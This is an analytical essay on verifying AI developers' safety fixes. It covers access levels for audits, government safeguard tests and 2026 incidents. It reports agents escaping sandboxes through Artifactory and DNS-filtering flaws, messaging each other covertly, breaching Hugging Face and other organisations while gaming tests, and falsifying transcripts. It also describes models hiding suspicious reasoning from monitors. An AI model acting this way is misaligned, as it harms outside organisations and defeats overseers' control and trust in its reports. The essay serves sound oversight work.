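A large language model is a file of billions of numbers called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so a reviewer can't look through them for a missing check. The training program has source code, but reading it reveals little about what the model learned. Comparing the weights before and after a correction also reveals little, because retraining usually changes many of them slightly, and a reviewer can't interpret a change to a single weight.

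Suppose a chatbot sometimes helps people break into company networks. Its developer could retrain the model to refuse, add a filter (often a second model that blocks dangerous requests and answers), or change the surrounding software, for example by cutting off the chatbot's internet access. An examiner can check the software change much as they would check a firmware fix. Retraining is the hardest to check because most of the evidence that it worked has to come from the model's behaviour.

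A chatbot's response to a forbidden request varies from one attempt to the next, much as the results of attacks on processors do. Retraining might reduce the number of times a chatbot gives forbidden help from 400 in 1,000 test attempts to four, but an attacker who can try 1,000 times would still have a 98% chance of getting help at least once. A developer that says it has fixed such a problem should therefore publish the rates of forbidden help before and after the fix, and describe the attempts it counted.

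A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses the word "metagaming" for cases in which a model reasons about how a test works in order to score better. A model can learn this kind of behaviour in training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test.

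Retraining can hide the evidence of a problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating. In experiments in 2025, OpenAI's researchers found that if training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out and keep cheating. Developers would then stop seeing signs of cheating, and the repair would appear to have worked. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that reward a model during training.

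### Five degrees of access to a model

The degrees of access for hardware have rough counterparts for AI, with one addition.

| What the examiner gets | Nearest equivalent for hardware | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Advisories and certificates | A way to judge whether the developer's account makes sense |
| Queries to the released system | The working device | How often known attacks still work |
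| Queries with safeguards off | None | Whether the model has changed or a filter is hiding its behaviour |
| Weights and internal activity | The binary | Stronger attacks, and further training to bring out hidden abilities |
| Training records and staff | Source code | How the behaviour arose and what the developer changed |

Turning the safeguards off shows whether the developer fixed the model itself or only its filter. If the chatbot refuses to help with the filter on but helps readily with it off, the developer has fixed only the filter, and anyone who gets past it can still get the model's help.

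An examiner can't rebuild a model the way a reviewer rebuilds firmware, because training a leading model is very expensive and small differences in the order of the calculations would normally produce different weights anyway. But the examiner can calculate a hash of the weights to at least identify the model that passed the test.

### Government tests of safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both tested safeguards for OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies published accounts of this work in September 2025.

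CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. It found two new security flaws that, combined with an attack on the model, could let an outsider take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, but it did not publish the attack's success rate after the repair.

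AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, a model without the usual refusals, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, and the company responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its rules, and further training of its filters.

Anthropic gave the institutes design documents and versions of its system ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers found several ways past its filters. One worked so generally that Anthropic says it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of patching the one example. That is much closer to a systemic fix than most vendors make after a single report.

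The testers worked with both companies over months and saw successive versions, so they could attack repaired safeguards as well as the originals. This is good practice, but neither company published before-and-after results for each repair, and customers have to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts.

Testing with safeguards off also carries risk. OpenAI's account of outside cyber evaluations includes a test in which AISI ran the model GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters off and with live internet access. The model took two unsanctioned actions that involved outside services. AISI said a possible contributing cause was that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet.

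### A repair that lasted less than two days

OpenAI's own tests went much more seriously wrong in July 2026. The company was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws when working as agents, which can run programs and work through a long task on their own. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. The agents could still get software packages through Artifactory, a product made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted internally.

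According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the trouble began in May, when agents started leaving messages for one another in Artifactory. On 26 May, some used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed signs of both at about that time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Responders investigated and found that the agents had gained administrator control of it.

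OpenAI repaired the service on 5 and 6 July. It removed a shared login, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, restricted the requests they could make, and brought a rebuilt copy online. Later on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed. The cyber tests resumed the next day.

Just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent used it to reach the internet again. Other agents set up a new message board on the service the same day. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass tests that many of them could not solve honestly.

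The three failed attempts on 6 July were very weak evidence that the repair worked, since three failures in a row are compatible with an attack that succeeds 63% of the time. The repair did fix something, because the agents' first attempts to become administrators of the rebuilt service failed, and they succeeded only on 13 July, through a different flaw. But OpenAI had closed only the route its responders had found, and left the agents connected to a complicated service whose other flaws could give them a way out. The leaders handling the response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

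Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that the company missed. OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on this point. It wrote in the summary that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report that they "could have".

### The corrections OpenAI announced in August

OpenAI announced its main corrections on 18 August and gave more detail in the technical report. It said it was moving risky work into stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network control and extending automated monitoring to more of its research. It was also changing its training to discourage the behaviour seen in July and rewriting its incident-response rules, and it had paused some training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber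 risks* (2026) adds that monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by an estimated 20%.

One of the new rules is easy to test. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the label "Changes made", the technical report includes tools that OpenAI "is developing" and access that it "is narrowing or removing", so a reader can't always tell which corrections were finished. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as telling reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later, the company wrote that it was strengthening them in response to the incident and, separately, to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. Both statements can be true, but a claimed fix is easier to check when the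 vendor says which defect each change is meant to correct.

OpenAI's best evidence for its new monitoring came from running the monitors on recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested an earlier correction in the same way. In a post on models that work for long periods, it says those safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour in a small set of old cases, and that it judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

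A replay is a sensible first check, and it shows that the monitors would have been useful in July. But like repeating the reported attack on patched firmware, it tests only a known case. OpenAI says it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. If the replay used those improved monitors, they had an advantage they won't have with the next incident.

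The technical report says that an internal group of OpenAI safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the corrections. OpenAI also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and suggest improvements.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July incident with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their access in unusual detail. Redwood Research also published the report on its own website.

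The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also interviewed nine researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

The investigators got far more than a customer would. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test the new set, the investigators took 100 messages at random and checked whether it included the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

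The investigators still could not query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had blocked access to, or inspect the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

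There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. It noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out.

Companies admit investigators voluntarily, and METR also writes that the risk of discouraging them from doing so again affected some of its decisions on drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The Huawei oversight board faced a similar pressure but, unlike METR, had government backing.

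The main limit for a buyer is the scope. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the safeguards and of the planned corrections. They also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. Of the seven claims in a remediation claim, the investigators could therefore test only part of the first. They established what the agents did and how they reasoned about it, which helps to judge OpenAI's diagnosis. Testing the rest would have taken different access:

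| Claim | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Training records and the model that led the attack |
| Removal | The rebuilt environment, and the old attacks to run against it |
| Variants | Permission to attack that environment in new ways |
| No new harm | The retrained models, with their reasoning |
| Coverage | A complete list of the systems used for training and testing |
| Installation | Settings and logs from a random sample of those systems |
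| Process | Records of every alert and how long staff took to act |

According to The Decoder, METR had already proposed a broader model for a full investigation, which includes asking whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, less than a month after the technical report, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to block access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups, the requests that turn a website's name into a numerical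 address. It used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot answered that the capital of France is Paris, the agent sent 18 more questions.

No damage was reported from those questions. The incident was a fair test of the August corrections because OpenAI had not arranged it. The network isolation failed, but the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is better evidence that the monitors work than the replay was, because nobody could have used a transcript of this incident to prepare them for it.

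OpenAI responded poorly to the alert. It had expected the run to stop automatically, and when that didn't happen, staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. The August rule allowed 30 minutes for the most serious alerts. Even if the rule didn't cover this alert, the confusion shows that OpenAI had not yet made the new procedure work in practice.

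OpenAI then looked for similar cases and found some. *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that the monitors had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, reviewers sometimes took this as a sign that it had failed to get out, even though its requests had reached outside services.

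OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers and limited domain-name lookups to a short approved list. It abandoned the model involved and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair to the system and run further attacks on it. It also told dozens of outside organisations that its agents had got round their security controls or affected their systems in other unwanted ways. One agent had entered an Australian government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and informed the government on 10 September.

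### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's explanation of the September failure includes an unusually clear admission that its safety case for the training run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A safety case is an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases.

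*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is an early proposal to apply safety cases to AI, so that developers would have to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI benefited from writing the assumption down, because it could then say exactly which part of the argument had failed. An outsider could also examine a written argument before the training starts, if the developer were willing to share it.

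OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which software rewards a model for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that OpenAI can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Its guidelines include having partly trained models repeatedly attack the sandbox, and storing the agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them. Such storage would directly help outside investigators such as METR, which found that agents in July had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

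By late autumn OpenAI had done some of this. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, describes an "offline world" for training and a large attack on its boundaries by OpenAI's own strongest models. The findings concern escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. The same kinds of failure occurred in July and September, so it is encouraging that OpenAI looked for variants and published what it found. The findings also show that the first version of the rebuilt system had security flaws.

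OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now trains its leading models without live internet access, attacks the system continuously, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and then to customers. OpenAI had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The document names the same reviewers as in August, an internal group and a board committee. OpenAI therefore designed the corrections, chose the attackers, and judged the results. No one appears to have published an outside test of the rebuilt environment by early December 2026, so a buyer has good evidence that OpenAI is working on the problem but only the company's word that the repairs hold.

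### Anthropic's corrections

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic rightly stopped the dangerous work first. But a pause prevents harm only while it lasts, and the claim that matters most comes when the developer restarts the work and says it is now safe. Useful evidence would come from repeating the misconfiguration in a closed environment to see whether the new controls catch it.

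Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. The disclosure alone doesn't show that the corrections failed, because companies often find old incidents while reviewing their records, as OpenAI did with the Australian portal. A buyer should ask when an incident happened as well as when the company announced it, because an incident that happened after the corrections casts doubt on them, while an earlier one casts doubt on the first investigation.

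### Is query access enough for an audit?

Most outsiders who test AI systems can only send queries and read the answers. Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on such tests in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that an auditor with the model's weights can use its internal calculations to search for harmful behaviour much more efficiently than by guessing at queries. The auditor can also train the model a little further to find out whether a correction removed an ability or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see training data, documents and the developer's internal test results as well, because these can point to problems that no set of queries would reveal.

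The argument for deeper access is especially strong when a developer claims to have fixed a system. A developer that has retrained a model against one set of attacks can easily show that those attacks now fail, but testers need deeper access to find out how easily the old behaviour could return. Querying the finished model would not have helped anyone check OpenAI's sandboxes, because the defects were in the network and in how staff responded.

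However, query access can reveal flaws. CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent largely by attacking the product. Casper and colleagues' point applies mainly when an auditor finds no flaws and the developer wants credit for that result.

Developers object that model weights are extremely valuable and easy to copy, so each auditor with access gives thieves another possible way to steal them. Details of a filter's design would help people bypass it. Companies also want to keep their training methods from competitors, which is why OpenAI limited what METR could quote. These concerns are reasonable, and theft is a concern for the public too, because a stolen model comes without its safeguards.

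Several arrangements would reduce the risk:

- A secure review room lets auditors work on the developer's premises and take away only agreed notes. METR's six days at OpenAI came close to this.
- An attested evaluation runs the auditor's tests in a trusted execution environment, which signs the result and the hash of the weights. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer need not see the tests. But the developer usually controls the machine, so the physical attacks of 2025 are a concern.
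- Graded audit levels would tell readers how deep an audit went. Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that runs from short audits with limited information to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company.

The graded levels would be the easiest to adopt, and would have helped readers in August. OpenAI could truthfully say that outsiders had investigated the incident, and many people probably assumed they had investigated the fixes too. Publishing the level and scope would make that misunderstanding less likely.

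### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the developer's ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

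In principle, the Commission could test most of the claims that METR had to leave out. But it would need staff who can do the work, and it might struggle to use its powers on a model that a company has trained but never put on the European market, like the one that led the July attack.

American rules rely more on what developers publish. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document describing how its practices match that law and the EU's code of practice. Regulators can use such a document to decide what to check, but someone still has to verify the claims in it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the California law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it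 was confident it had complied. Outsiders would find it hard to settle the dispute because the company holds most of the evidence.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. California plans a registry of AI auditors, which could help a customer learn who carried out an audit, but the customer would still need to know what the auditor saw.

Developers have also made promises that no law enforces. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

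Embedded evaluators could improve on a six-day visit, because they would be present when a repair fails and could watch staff respond to an alert. Their value will depend on whether they can choose what to examine, attack a repaired system with their own methods, and publish a bad result without the company's permission. The pledges leave these terms open.
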